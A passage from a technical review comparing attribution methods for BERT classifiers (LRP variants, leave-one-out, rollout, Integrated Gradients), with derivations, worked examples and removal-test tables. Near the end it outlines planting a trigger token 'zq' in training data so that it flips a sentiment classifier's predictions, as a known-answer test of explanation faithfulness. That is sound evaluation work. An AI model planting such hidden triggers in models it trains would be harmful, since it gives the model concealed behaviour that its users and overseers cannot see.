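The correlation with leave-one-out is best treated as a test of one use of attribution scores, not as a ranking of methods by faithfulness. The alternatives that Neely and colleagues recommend also have limits. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests, which at least examine the model's behaviour. In 2022 they also recommended asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, but under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They acknowledged in 2021 that agreement can still show whether one method can stand in for another.

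### How well a method agrees with itself

Low agreement between methods might be mostly noise if retraining the model greatly changed a method's scores. Wu and Ong's retraining test also covered tweets (SemEval) and IMDb. For LRP, the two models' scores correlated at 0.83 on SemEval and 0.81 on IMDb. For attention tracing, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.79. These values lie between the results for SST-5 and Yelp-5.

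Applying the same method to two models therefore gives considerably more similar results than applying different methods to one model usually does. This comparison is approximate because Wu and Ong's versions of LRP and attention tracing differ from CP-LRP and rollout. Still, correlations such as 0.08 or 0.22 are so much lower that random variation in training is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement between methods.

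The two models in each pair also started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the second round of training. Models pre-trained separately might produce less similar scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) changed the weights more drastically, adding random noise to create ten variants of DistilBERT. It then scored each token by the average attention it received across all heads and layers. For ten sentences, the average Spearman correlation between the variants' rankings was 0.64. Of the 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed places in more than a tenth of the comparisons.

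The paper presents the noise as a simulation of separate training runs, but the noise was roughly 20 times as large as the weight changes from fine-tuning. With fine-tuned variants, the corresponding figure was 14.5% instead of 88%. The correlation of 0.64 therefore probably exaggerates the instability a researcher would see after fine-tuning the same encoder again.

High self-agreement also doesn't mean that a method identifies the words the classifier relies on. Attention tracing was fairly consistent between models, but deleting its highest-scoring words reduced accuracy about as much as deleting random words. For all four methods, including attention tracing, Wu and Ong also found strong correlations between the scores that words received on different datasets.

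## Why does relevance propagation differ from leave-one-out?

In a linear network, LRP with the epsilon rule gives the same scores as leave-one-out. The two methods therefore differ in BERT because of its nonlinear operations. Attention contains two, the softmax and products of numbers that both depend on the input. AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the order in which a program multiplies, and its softmax rule uses the effect of a tiny change to estimate the effect of removing a token.

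CP-LRP uses neither rule in attention, but its correlation with leave-one-out on short film reviews is still only 0.52. LRP divides up the score of one input, while leave-one-out compares the scores of two inputs, so some of the disagreement isn't an error in either method.

### The order of multiplication

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that attribution methods should give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function (implementation invariance), because otherwise the scores may reflect unimportant details of the implementation.

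Leave-one-out gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, because it uses only their outputs. Gradients do too, because the chain rule gives the same derivative of the output with respect to an input whether we calculate it directly or through intermediate steps. LRP replaces the derivatives at these steps with its own rules, which don't always combine in the same way, so its attributions can differ between two such networks.

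You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks the property. Their example is the earlier product $x_1 x_2 x_3 = 24$, with inputs 2, 3 and 4. If the program computes $x_1 x_2$ first, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the intermediate result, then splits the latter equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, giving them 6 each. If the program computes $x_2 x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the 12 instead.

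| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's rule, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP's rule, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient × Input, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Each multiplication halves the relevance, so an input's share depends on how many multiplications lie between it and the output. Integrated Gradients conserves the score without this dependence.

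Additions don't cause the same problem under the epsilon rule. For 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, it gives the three terms relevances of 4, −3 and 1, whatever order they are added in. *Always Keep Your Promises* suggests instead dividing relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute size. The relevances are then 0.57, 0.43 and 1.00 for (4 − 3) + 1, but 1.33, 0.50 and 0.17 for 4 + (−3 + 1).

The treatment of biases matters as well. According to You and colleagues, the first known counterexample to LRP's invariance came from rearranging ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with 0. The following two networks are equivalent in this way:

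$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. If the bias of −1 keeps its own relevance, the epsilon rule gives the inputs relevance scores of 3 and −1 in both networks. If a researcher redistributes the bias's relevance in proportion to the inputs' contributions, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second.

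The most extreme case comes from image models. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses networks in which some image regions have no connection to the output, so a correct method would give them no relevance. The paper adds a linear layer in which the contributions of these regions cancel out, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The $z^+$ rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance only to positive contributions, then assigns nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

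For example, let $a = 1$ be a connected feature and $b = 5$ a disconnected one. An added layer computes $n_1 = a + 10b = 51$ and $n_2 = 10b = 50$, and the output is $n_1 - n_2 = 1$. The $z^+$ rule assigns all the relevance to $n_1$, and $b$ receives 50/51 of it. The epsilon rule gives $n_1$ a relevance of 51 and $n_2$ a relevance of −50, so $b$ gets 50 − 50 = 0. CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the epsilon rule for BERT's linear layers, so they would also give $b$ zero relevance here.

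### Two versions of one attention network

You and colleagues also measured the effect of reordering in trained networks. They used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and shrank each image to 14 × 14 pixels, which gave a sequence of 196 inputs. Each network had one attention layer without a softmax. Its output is a plain product of the query, key and value matrices, which a program can compute in either order:

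$$(QK^\top)V = Q(K^\top V)$$

The two networks shared the same weights and classified 85% of the digits correctly, but they multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's rule assigns half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys in the first network, and half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values in the second.

The table shows the average Pearson correlations between scores. For leave-one-out, You and colleagues set one pixel at a time to zero.

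| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, in each network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, but this dependence is too small to explain the near-zero correlations with leave-one-out. Two sets of scores with a correlation of $\rho$ can both have a correlation of up to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with a third set, which is about 0.95 for $\rho = 0.79$. Most of the disagreement must therefore have a cause that both versions of the network share.

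As on the film reviews, Integrated Gradients disagrees with leave-one-out even though it is implementation-invariant, and You and colleagues conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient. The exact values may be unreliable because You and colleagues again used the normalisation that can reverse a correlation's sign. The figure of 0.79 is probably more reliable than the others because AttnLRP's scores should add up to roughly the same logit in both networks.

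The experiment doesn't transfer directly to BERT. BERT's softmax needs the complete product $QK^\top$ before the multiplication by $V$, so changing the order would change the function. You et al. infer only that standard attention may also violate the property. Two researchers who run the same BERT code with the same LRP rules also get the same scores, so the choice of implementation doesn't add random variation.

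### From a small change to a removal

AttnLRP derives its softmax rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by its tangent. Achtibat and colleagues write each operation $f_j$ as:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the slope of the operation with respect to input $i$ at a reference point. If that point is the actual input, each input receives the same relevance as under Gradient × Input. The term $\tilde{b}_j$ acts as a bias and contains everything else, including the approximation error. Leave-one-out measures the whole change after a removal, including the part that the linear approximation leaves out, while LRP assigns that part to the bias.

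For a single attention head, we can calculate how far apart the two results are. Let token $i$ have the softmax input $s_i$, the attention weight $\alpha_i$ and a single-number value $v_i$, and let the head's output $y$ be the target score. AttnLRP's rules give $s_i$ the relevance:

$$R(s_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_i\, \alpha_i (v_i - y)$$

Hiding the token with the attention mask gives a leave-one-out score of $a_i = \alpha_i (v_i - y)/(1 - \alpha_i)$, as in the earlier one-head example. Combining the two equations gives:

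$$R(s_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_i (1 - \alpha_i)\, a_i$$

The relevance at the softmax input is therefore the leave-one-out score multiplied by $s_i(1 - \alpha_i)/2$. This factor grows with $s_i$, even though attention weights depend only on the differences between softmax inputs. If $s_i$ is negative, the relevance has the opposite sign to the leave-one-out score. The token also receives relevance through its value, so its total score can still have the right sign.

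You et al. expect softmax propagation to fail in two situations. In the first, the softmax inputs are large but similar. Suppose four tokens have equal inputs, so each has a weight of 0.25. The target score is the first token's weight. The table compares the first token's relevance at the softmax input with the actual effect of two kinds of removal.

| | All inputs 0.1 | All inputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
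| Relevance of the first input | 0.019 | 1.875 |
| Drop in the weight if that input becomes 0 | 0.018 | 0.250 |
| Drop in the weight if the mask hides the token | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the inputs are 0.1, changing one of them to 0 is a small step, and the tangent predicts the result well. When they are 10, the tangent predicts a drop of 1.875 in a weight that is only 0.25. The slopes are the same in both columns, so they don't determine how the weight responds to a large change. Masking removes the whole weight in both cases, so as an estimate of masking's effect, the relevance is far too low when the inputs are 0.1 and far too high when they are 10.

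In the second situation, the softmax inputs are uniform, and the equal attention weights reflect default behaviour rather than evidence from the text. You et al. argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the tokens, while leave-one-out would give each token almost nothing if its features are close to 0. The softmax rule can't cause this even spread when the inputs are all 0, because it multiplies by those inputs and returns 0 for each token.

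An even spread can instead come from the values. If four tokens each have a weight of 0.25 and a value of 2, the head's output is 2. Hiding any one token leaves the average at 2, so leave-one-out gives every token 0. CP-LRP gives each token 0.5, and AttnLRP gives each 0.25 through its value. In this example, CP-LRP therefore disagrees more with leave-one-out because it bypasses the softmax.

### A constant that changes only the relevance

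The two columns of the last table differ by a constant of 9.9 in every softmax input. Adding a constant $c$ to all the inputs of a softmax never changes its output, because the factor $\exp(c)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It does change the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the inputs:

$$R'(s_i) = (s_i + c)\Big(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_m R(\alpha_m)\Big) = R(s_i) + c\Big(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_m R(\alpha_m)\Big)$$

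The added terms sum to zero because the attention weights sum to 1, so the constant moves relevance between inputs without changing the total. In the earlier AttnLRP example, the softmax inputs were 2.1 and 1.0, the values were 2 and −2, and the output was 1. Adding different constants gives these relevances:

| Constant | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | −0.38 | 0.41 |
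| 10 | 4.54 | −4.13 | 0.41 |
| −2.1 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The attention weights and the head's output are the same in every row, yet the second input's relevance changes sign.

BERT has a parameter that adds such a constant. The key bias $b_K$ adds $q_i \cdot b_K$ to every softmax input in row $i$, so changing it doesn't affect the output. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, it doesn't affect AttnLRP's token scores either, provided that the biases keep their own relevance. For dimension $r$, the part of the key at position $j$ that comes from the token receives:

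$$\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{64}}\, q_{ir}\, (x_j W_K)_r \Big(R(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij} \sum_m R(\alpha_{im})\Big)$$

This expression doesn't contain $b_K$, and in the query's relevance the added terms sum to zero across the tokens. A shift from the key bias therefore affects relevances read at the softmax inputs but disappears before it reaches the tokens. Differences in $s_i$ that come from the tokens themselves don't cancel, so the linearisation error remains.

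### Which layers matter

To locate the disagreement in BERT-base, You and colleagues combined the two LRP variants. They bypassed the softmax in some layers, as CP-LRP does, and kept AttnLRP in the rest. The table gives average correlations with leave-one-out for some of these combinations.

| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
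| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 9–12 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST-2, bypassing the softmax in only the upper six layers gives the highest correlation of any combination, 0.55. Bypassing it in the lower six as well reduces the correlation to 0.52. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP's rules may be more useful in early layers, but a difference of 0.03 without error estimates is weak evidence.

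Several layers contribute to the improvement. Changing only layer 10 raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, and changing any other single layer raises it to at most 0.28. The separate gains from layers 7 to 12 add up to 0.28, close to the gain of 0.33 from changing all six together.

You et al. observed flatter attention in several middle and late layers. This fits their account of the softmax error, but they didn't vary the flatness of the attention to test whether it causes the disagreement.

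On IMDB, the correlation stays between 0.20 and 0.30 for every combination and doesn't show the same pattern. Bypassing the softmax in the lower layers improves agreement slightly, while bypassing it in the top two makes agreement worse than with AttnLRP. The evidence that the error lies mainly in the later layers therefore comes from the short reviews.

This test also changes two things at once, because CP-LRP both bypasses the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. The second change doubles the relevance that passes through attention to the values, relative to the residual connection. You et al. acknowledge that the difference between the methods reflects both the softmax rule and the equal split. Keeping the split but discarding the half that goes to the attention weights would help separate the two effects.

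### Dividing one score or comparing two

More accurate propagation rules wouldn't make LRP agree completely with leave-one-out. Suppose that a logit is the sum of a separate term $m_i$ for each token and a joint term $t_{ij}$ for each pair, and that a joint term disappears if either token is missing. Leave-one-out gives each token its joint terms in full. Shapley values, which conserve the total, give each member of a pair half:

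$$a_i = m_i + \sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij}, \qquad \phi_i = m_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij}$$

Even an exact division of the score among the tokens differs from leave-one-out by half of the token's joint terms. These terms are positive for words that matter only together and negative for redundant words.

In the earlier review "a tedious, charmless film", the leave-one-out scores are 0.1 for "tedious" and 0.2 for "charmless", and the two words' joint effect is 3.5. These values imply separate terms of 3.3 and 3.4 and a joint term of −3.2. Dividing the joint term equally gives "tedious" 1.7 and "charmless" 1.8, which add up to 3.5. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.3, so no method that distributes the full 3.5 could match them.

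Like Shapley values, CP-LRP and AttnLRP aim to divide a single total, though they don't compute Shapley values for the whole network. Achtibat and colleagues value this division because it relates the size of each relevance score to the model's output. A user needs leave-one-out to find out what would happen if a word were missing, and a method that divides the logit to account for its current value.

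The published correlations don't show how much of the disagreement in BERT comes from this difference in purpose. Exact Shapley values would be a useful comparison for short reviews, since ten tokens have only 1,024 subsets. If they also correlated at about 0.5 with leave-one-out, CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 would be much weaker evidence that its rules are at fault.

You and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that no method can faithfully explain polynomial functions with correlated inputs by scoring each feature separately. This result is an argument for scoring groups of features. In the example, leave-one-out would give a group containing both adjectives a score of 3.5, equal to the sum of their Shapley values.

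### Treating attention as one unit

You et al. suggest that LRP could propagate relevance through a larger attention block as one unit. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, an equal three-way split would give each input 8, regardless of the order of multiplication. A rule for a whole attention block could similarly avoid both the repeated halving and the separate approximation of the softmax.

The idea comes from canonization, in which researchers rewrite a network in a standard form before applying LRP. In image networks, they often merge batch normalisation, which after training is a fixed scale and shift, with the neighbouring linear layer. They can't do this with BERT's LayerNorm because its standard deviation changes with every input. Merging layers also leaves the LRP rules for products and the softmax unchanged.

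*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), whose authors include developers of LRP, accepts that implementation invariance is desirable and that LRP violates it. The paper names consecutive linear operations, such as a convolution followed by batch normalisation, as one cause. It also describes a $\gamma$ rule that favours positive contributions by an adjustable amount and becomes the epsilon rule at $\gamma = 0$. Canonization alone doesn't settle how to apply LRP, because the choice of $\gamma$ for each layer can also greatly affect the quality of the explanations.

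You et al. neither specify nor test a rule for attention blocks, and leave a remedy to future work. Such a rule would have to divide the block's output among its input vectors without depending on the intermediate queries, keys and weights. The scores could still depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries between blocks.

*Always Keep Your Promises* defines rules for 47 basic operations instead of whole blocks. With these rules, its software covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures without model-specific code. However, working at this level makes the scores depend on more intermediate steps.

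LRP's developers defended parts of AttnLRP before You and colleagues published their criticism, so they weren't replying to it directly. Achtibat and colleagues agree that stopping relevance at the softmax and LayerNorm considerably improved on earlier versions of LRP, but object that this avoids the problem of propagating relevance through nonlinear operations instead of solving it. Arras and colleagues accept the hidden-bias explanation for the relevance that the softmax rule loses. They also describe linearising parts of the model as a simplifying assumption used in these methods to decompose a logit.

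Neither group judges LRP mainly by its agreement with leave-one-out. In Arras and colleagues' verb test on BERT, AttnLRP identified the subject more often than CP-LRP did, while You and colleagues found the opposite order. Both results can hold because a method can be better at finding the word that determines a verb's form and worse at predicting how the logit changes when each word is missing.

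You et al. also limit their claims to the product example, a small linear-attention network and BERT. They tested only one set of LRP design choices and relied mainly on Pearson correlations and removal curves. Part of the measured disagreement could come from how BERT responds to the masked inputs.

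## Which method best identifies the tokens the model relies on?

Removal tests remove tokens in the order of their attribution scores and measure how the model's output changes. In such tests on BERT-base, CP-LRP and AttnLRP identified influential tokens much better than attention rollout. They also did better than leave-one-out on long film reviews, but on short reviews the results of these three methods were too close to rank. The tests have weaknesses, and changing how tokens are removed or which output is measured can change which method does best.

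### Removing tokens in order

A MoRF curve (most relevant first) shows the target score as tokens disappear from the highest-scoring to the lowest. With a good ranking, it falls quickly. A LeRF curve (least relevant first) uses the opposite order and should stay high for as long as possible. If $M_k$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scoring tokens and $L_k$ the input without its $k$ lowest-scoring ones, the average gap between the curves over $n$ removals is:

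$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ f(L_k) - f(M_k) \right]$$

A larger gap is better. Random rankings have an average gap of 0, because removing tokens from either end does the same damage on average.

For the earlier review "a tedious, charmless film", the negative-class logit is 3.0. Removing "tedious" lowers it by 0.1, removing "charmless" lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 3.5. Suppose also that "film" always adds 0.4 and "a" adds nothing, and that we ignore the comma. Leave-one-out then ranks the words, from highest to lowest, as "film", "charmless", "tedious", "a". Shapley values rank "charmless" (1.8) and "tedious" (1.7) ahead of "film" (0.4). The table shows the logit after each removal.

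| Words removed | Leave-one-out, MoRF | Leave-one-out, LeRF | Shapley values, MoRF | Shapley values, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Average of 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.80 |

The gap is about 0.3 for leave-one-out and 1.7 for Shapley values. All four curves start and end at the same logits, so the difference comes entirely from the steps in between.

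Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use particular points on these curves, usually with the predicted class's probability $p$ as the output:

$$\mathrm{comp}_k = p(x) - p(M_k), \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = p(x) - p(L_{n-k})$$

As in the tests of ALTI, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. With the logits from the example and $k = 2$, leave-one-out has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.1, while Shapley values have 3.5 and 0.4. Shapley values therefore do better on comprehensiveness, and leave-one-out does better on sufficiency. "Film" and "charmless" are enough to keep the logit at 2.9, but removing them only lowers it to 2.4 because "tedious" remains.

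### Restoring and pruning tokens

Ali and colleagues ran two tests that replace tokens with [UNK]. Their activation test starts from a text of only [UNK] tokens and restores the original tokens from the highest-scoring down. They record the probability of the correct class at each step, and a larger area under the curve is better. The text after $k$ restorations is the same as in a LeRF test after $n - k$ removals, so an activation curve is a LeRF curve in reverse.

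The pruning test also removes low-scoring tokens first, but it ranks them by absolute score and measures the squared change in the logits. A smaller area under the curve is better. Neither test begins by removing the most relevant tokens, so both show which tokens are enough to preserve an output rather than which ones are necessary.

The classifier was again the one that takes only its tokenizer and initial embeddings from BERT, not a standard fine-tuned BERT. It was 88.1% accurate on IMDB. In the table, "gradient-weighted attention" refers to Chefer and colleagues' second method.

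| Method | SST-2: activation area | SST-2: pruning error | IMDB: activation area | IMDB: pruning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 |
| Attention of the last layer | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.708 | 1.65 |
| Attention flow | 0.711 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.738 | 1.04 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.872 | 1.63 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
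| CP-LRP | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

CP-LRP had the best results in both tests on all seven text datasets, which also included tweets and dialogue. Ali and colleagues developed CP-LRP themselves, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests did not include leave-one-out or blank-out.

On SST-2, rollout covers 64% of the distance from random scores to CP-LRP in the pruning test but only 20% in the activation test. This gap is probably due in part to rollout's scores being unsigned. A high activation area requires restoring words that support the correct class before words that oppose it, and unsigned scores don't distinguish the two. The pruning test uses absolute scores for every method, so the lack of signs doesn't put rollout at a disadvantage there.

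On IMDB, gradient-weighted attention does better than rollout in the activation test but worse in the pruning test. This may be because gradient-weighted attention sets negative entries to 0, so words that oppose the class look unimportant. The pruning test removes these words early, which changes the logits.

Classifier errors further complicate the activation test. If a method explains the predicted class and ranks words faithfully, the test first restores the words that caused the error, which lowers the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, where accuracy was 81.3%, this could affect almost a fifth of the reviews.

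### Deleting words from BERT

Wu and Ong tested fine-tuned BERT models on SST-5, SemEval, IMDb and Yelp-5. They took sentences that BERT had classified correctly, deleted words starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked accuracy. Accuracy fell similarly for LRP, Gradient × Input and the plain gradient. With attention tracing, it fell about as slowly as with random deletion.

This result doesn't apply directly to attention rollout, which includes the residual connections. In Ali and colleagues' tests, rollout did better than random scores on every text dataset.

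Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it changes only when a deletion changes the predicted class. LRP and the two gradient methods might differ more if compared by their effect on the logit. Wu and Ong used unsigned scores, so a word that opposed the prediction could be among the first deleted.

### Leave-one-out against LRP

You et al. drew MoRF and LeRF curves for the BERT-base models from their correlation test. They summarize each curve with a value they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), but they count a low value as good for MoRF, so these values behave like average remaining logits.

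| Method | SST-2: LeRF | SST-2: MoRF | SST-2: gap | IMDB: LeRF | IMDB: MoRF | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2.85 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

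Rollout's gap is less than half that of either LRP variant on SST-2 and less than a quarter on IMDB. Integrated Gradients has a negative gap on IMDB, meaning that removing the tokens it ranked least relevant hurt the prediction more than removing those it ranked most relevant.

Leave-one-out, AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ by at most 0.05 on SST-2. This difference means little, because changing the rule in a single layer has a larger effect. In the layer-by-layer results of You et al., bypassing the softmax in layers 2 to 12 produces a gap of 0.98. Bypassing it in layer 1 as well, which turns the method into CP-LRP, reduces the gap to 0.79. That change of 0.19 is nearly four times the largest difference between the three methods.

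The IMDB result is more robust. LRP's gap was between 6.33 and 6.76 with every combination of rules in the layer-by-layer test, about twice that of leave-one-out. You et al. write that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP in removal tests, but CP-LRP is slightly ahead in their own IMDB results.

A method's correlation with leave-one-out is a poor predictor of its removal curves. On SST-2, the combination of rules with the highest correlation, which bypasses the softmax in layers 7 to 12, had a gap of only 0.77. AttnLRP had a gap of 0.83 despite its much lower correlation.

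### How leave-one-out can lose

Leave-one-out measures how removing one token from the complete text changes the model's output. If the curve uses the same removal operation and the same output, no method can beat leave-one-out at the first step. In MoRF order, it starts with the token whose removal lowers the logit most, and in LeRF order with the token whose removal lowers it least or raises it most.

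The advantage can disappear from the second step on, when the text is no longer complete. In the worked example, removing "film" is the best first step because it leaves a logit of 2.6 rather than 2.8. After two steps, following the leave-one-out ranking has lowered the logit to 2.4, while following the other ranking has removed both adjectives and lowered it to −0.5.

Recalculating the scores after every removal doesn't necessarily solve this. In the example, it would produce the same order, because each adjective still makes the other redundant once "film" is gone. It would also take about 210 forward passes for a 20-token review.

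On IMDB, leave-one-out has a further disadvantage because it scores single tokens, while the curves remove 16-token blocks. A block containing the same complaint three times could matter a lot even if each of its tokens scores almost 0. Masking whole blocks would measure their effect directly, and a 512-token review has only 32 of them. The gap of 3.14 therefore understates what leave-one-out could achieve if it scored blocks.

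Redundancy doesn't fully explain the SST-2 result, however. In the worked example it worsens both of leave-one-out's curves, but on SST-2 leave-one-out has the highest LeRF average of the five methods. It is weak only on the MoRF curve, where it barely beats Integrated Gradients and rollout. The published averages don't show at which step the LRP variants overtake leave-one-out.

### Different tests, different winners

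Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, compared 16 methods on BERT-base, using the same fine-tuned models for SST-2 and IMDB as You and colleagues. They replaced 10% to 90% of the tokens with [MASK] and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. They also call this average AOPC, but here a high value is good when the top-ranked tokens are masked first.

Their own method, PR-AG, treats every token at every layer as a node in a graph. It weights the connections by attention times its gradient and scores the nodes with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. "Partial LRP" is the method Voita and colleagues developed for attention heads. The benchmark did not include leave-one-out, CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

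| Method | SST-2: top tokens masked (higher is better) | SST-2: bottom tokens masked (lower is better) | IMDB: top tokens masked | IMDB: bottom tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.354 | 0.123 |
| Partial LRP | 0.371 | 0.163 | 0.323 | 0.057 |
| TransAtt | 0.399 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 0.045 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.026 |
| PR-AG | 0.412 | 0.122 | 0.380 | 0.012 |

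Rollout was the worst of the 16 methods at finding the most important tokens on SST-2. On IMDB, it ranked seventh at this, ahead of partial LRP, but second to last when the test removed the lowest-ranked tokens first. A paper that reported only one removal order could therefore make rollout look average or one of the worst methods on IMDB, depending on the order.

The choice of output to measure can make an even larger difference. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, masking rollout's top tokens produced the smallest drop in probability of all 16 methods. Azarkhalili and colleagues also measured accuracy after masking, and there rollout came third, lowering accuracy to 63%, compared with 62% for PR-AG and 61% for the best method.

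Two research groups tested the same models and disagree on whether Integrated Gradients or rollout performs better. They can be compared by the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which is the drop in probability for top tokens minus the drop for bottom tokens. Azarkhalili and colleagues report gaps of 0.25 on SST-2 and 0.32 on IMDB for Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.10 and 0.23 for rollout. In You and colleagues' results, rollout is ahead on both datasets.

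The two groups used different outputs, removal steps and units. Azarkhalili and colleagues also tuned Integrated Gradients, LIME and one other method on a tenth of the test data, but left the remaining methods at their default settings. This could explain some of the difference, and it makes the comparison with rollout less fair.

### Circular tests and damaged texts

A removal test can favour methods that use the same removal operation. For example, blank-out with [UNK] would have an advantage in a MoRF test that also replaces tokens with [UNK]. LRP and rollout don't remove tokens, so a shared operation can't explain why LRP beats leave-one-out on IMDB. A fairer test would use one operation to calculate the attribution scores and a different one to draw the MoRF curves.

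Some methods use a removal test to produce their scores. Contrast-CAT, from Han and colleagues, compares a text's internal vectors with those of reference texts that the model confidently assigns to other classes, which gives one set of token scores per reference. It then deletes the highest-scoring tokens in each set, measures the drop in probability and keeps only the sets whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the average.

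Han and colleagues then tested the averaged scores by removing tokens. When the most relevant tokens were removed first (MoRF), Contrast-CAT's average AOPC was 1.3 times that of the best competing method. Contrast-CAT also selects its scores using a removal test, which is a legitimate way to find influential tokens but makes success in a similar test less surprising. Giving the competing methods the same selection step would show how much of the lead comes from it.

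Most points on a removal curve also come from texts unlike the training data. In Azarkhalili and colleagues' benchmark, five of the nine masking levels hide at least half of the tokens.

Subtracting one curve from the other cancels only the damage that both orders cause equally. Removing content words first leaves a string of function words, while the reverse order leaves a list of content words. A classifier might respond differently to these two kinds of broken text for reasons unrelated to the evidence they contain. Including damaged examples when fine-tuning a new classifier, as Hase and colleagues propose, would reduce this problem.

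### Tests with a known answer

Planting a shortcut avoids having to guess which tokens the model uses. For a sentiment classifier, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Insert a meaningless marker such as "zq" into some of the training reviews and label all of these reviews negative.
2. Fine-tune BERT and check that adding the marker to positive test reviews changes the prediction to negative.
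3. Explain the predictions for these altered reviews and count how often each method gives the marker the highest score.

The second step matters most because it shows that the model uses the marker. The researcher then knows that a faithful method should rank that token highly, without asking people which explanations look convincing.

The kind of shortcut affects which method does well. Leave-one-out easily finds a single decisive marker, because hiding it restores the original prediction. If either of two markers is enough to trigger the shortcut, hiding one changes little, so leave-one-out can miss both. If the shortcut needs both markers, hiding either one removes the whole effect, so leave-one-out counts that effect twice. A balanced evaluation would include all three designs. Even then, a method that finds artificial markers may do worse on ordinary reviews, where the evidence is weaker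 and more scattered.

Arras and colleagues' verb test is the closest published equivalent to a planted-shortcut test for LRP on BERT. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on it. However, the verb test assumes that BERT used the subject, whereas a planted shortcut lets the researcher check what the model used.

Azarkhalili and colleagues instead added text that should not matter, placing neutral sentences before and after IMDB reviews. They then measured how well each method's top tokens stayed within the original review. With 100 to 200 tokens added on each side, the top 10% of tokens scored 0.71 for PR-AG and 0.61 for raw attention, where 1 is perfect. They did not report results for rollout or LRP.

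The test assumes that the classifier ignores the added sentences. A separate sentiment model had labelled them neutral, and accuracy stayed above 92%, but they could still have affected the logit. If they did, a faithful method should give them some relevance.

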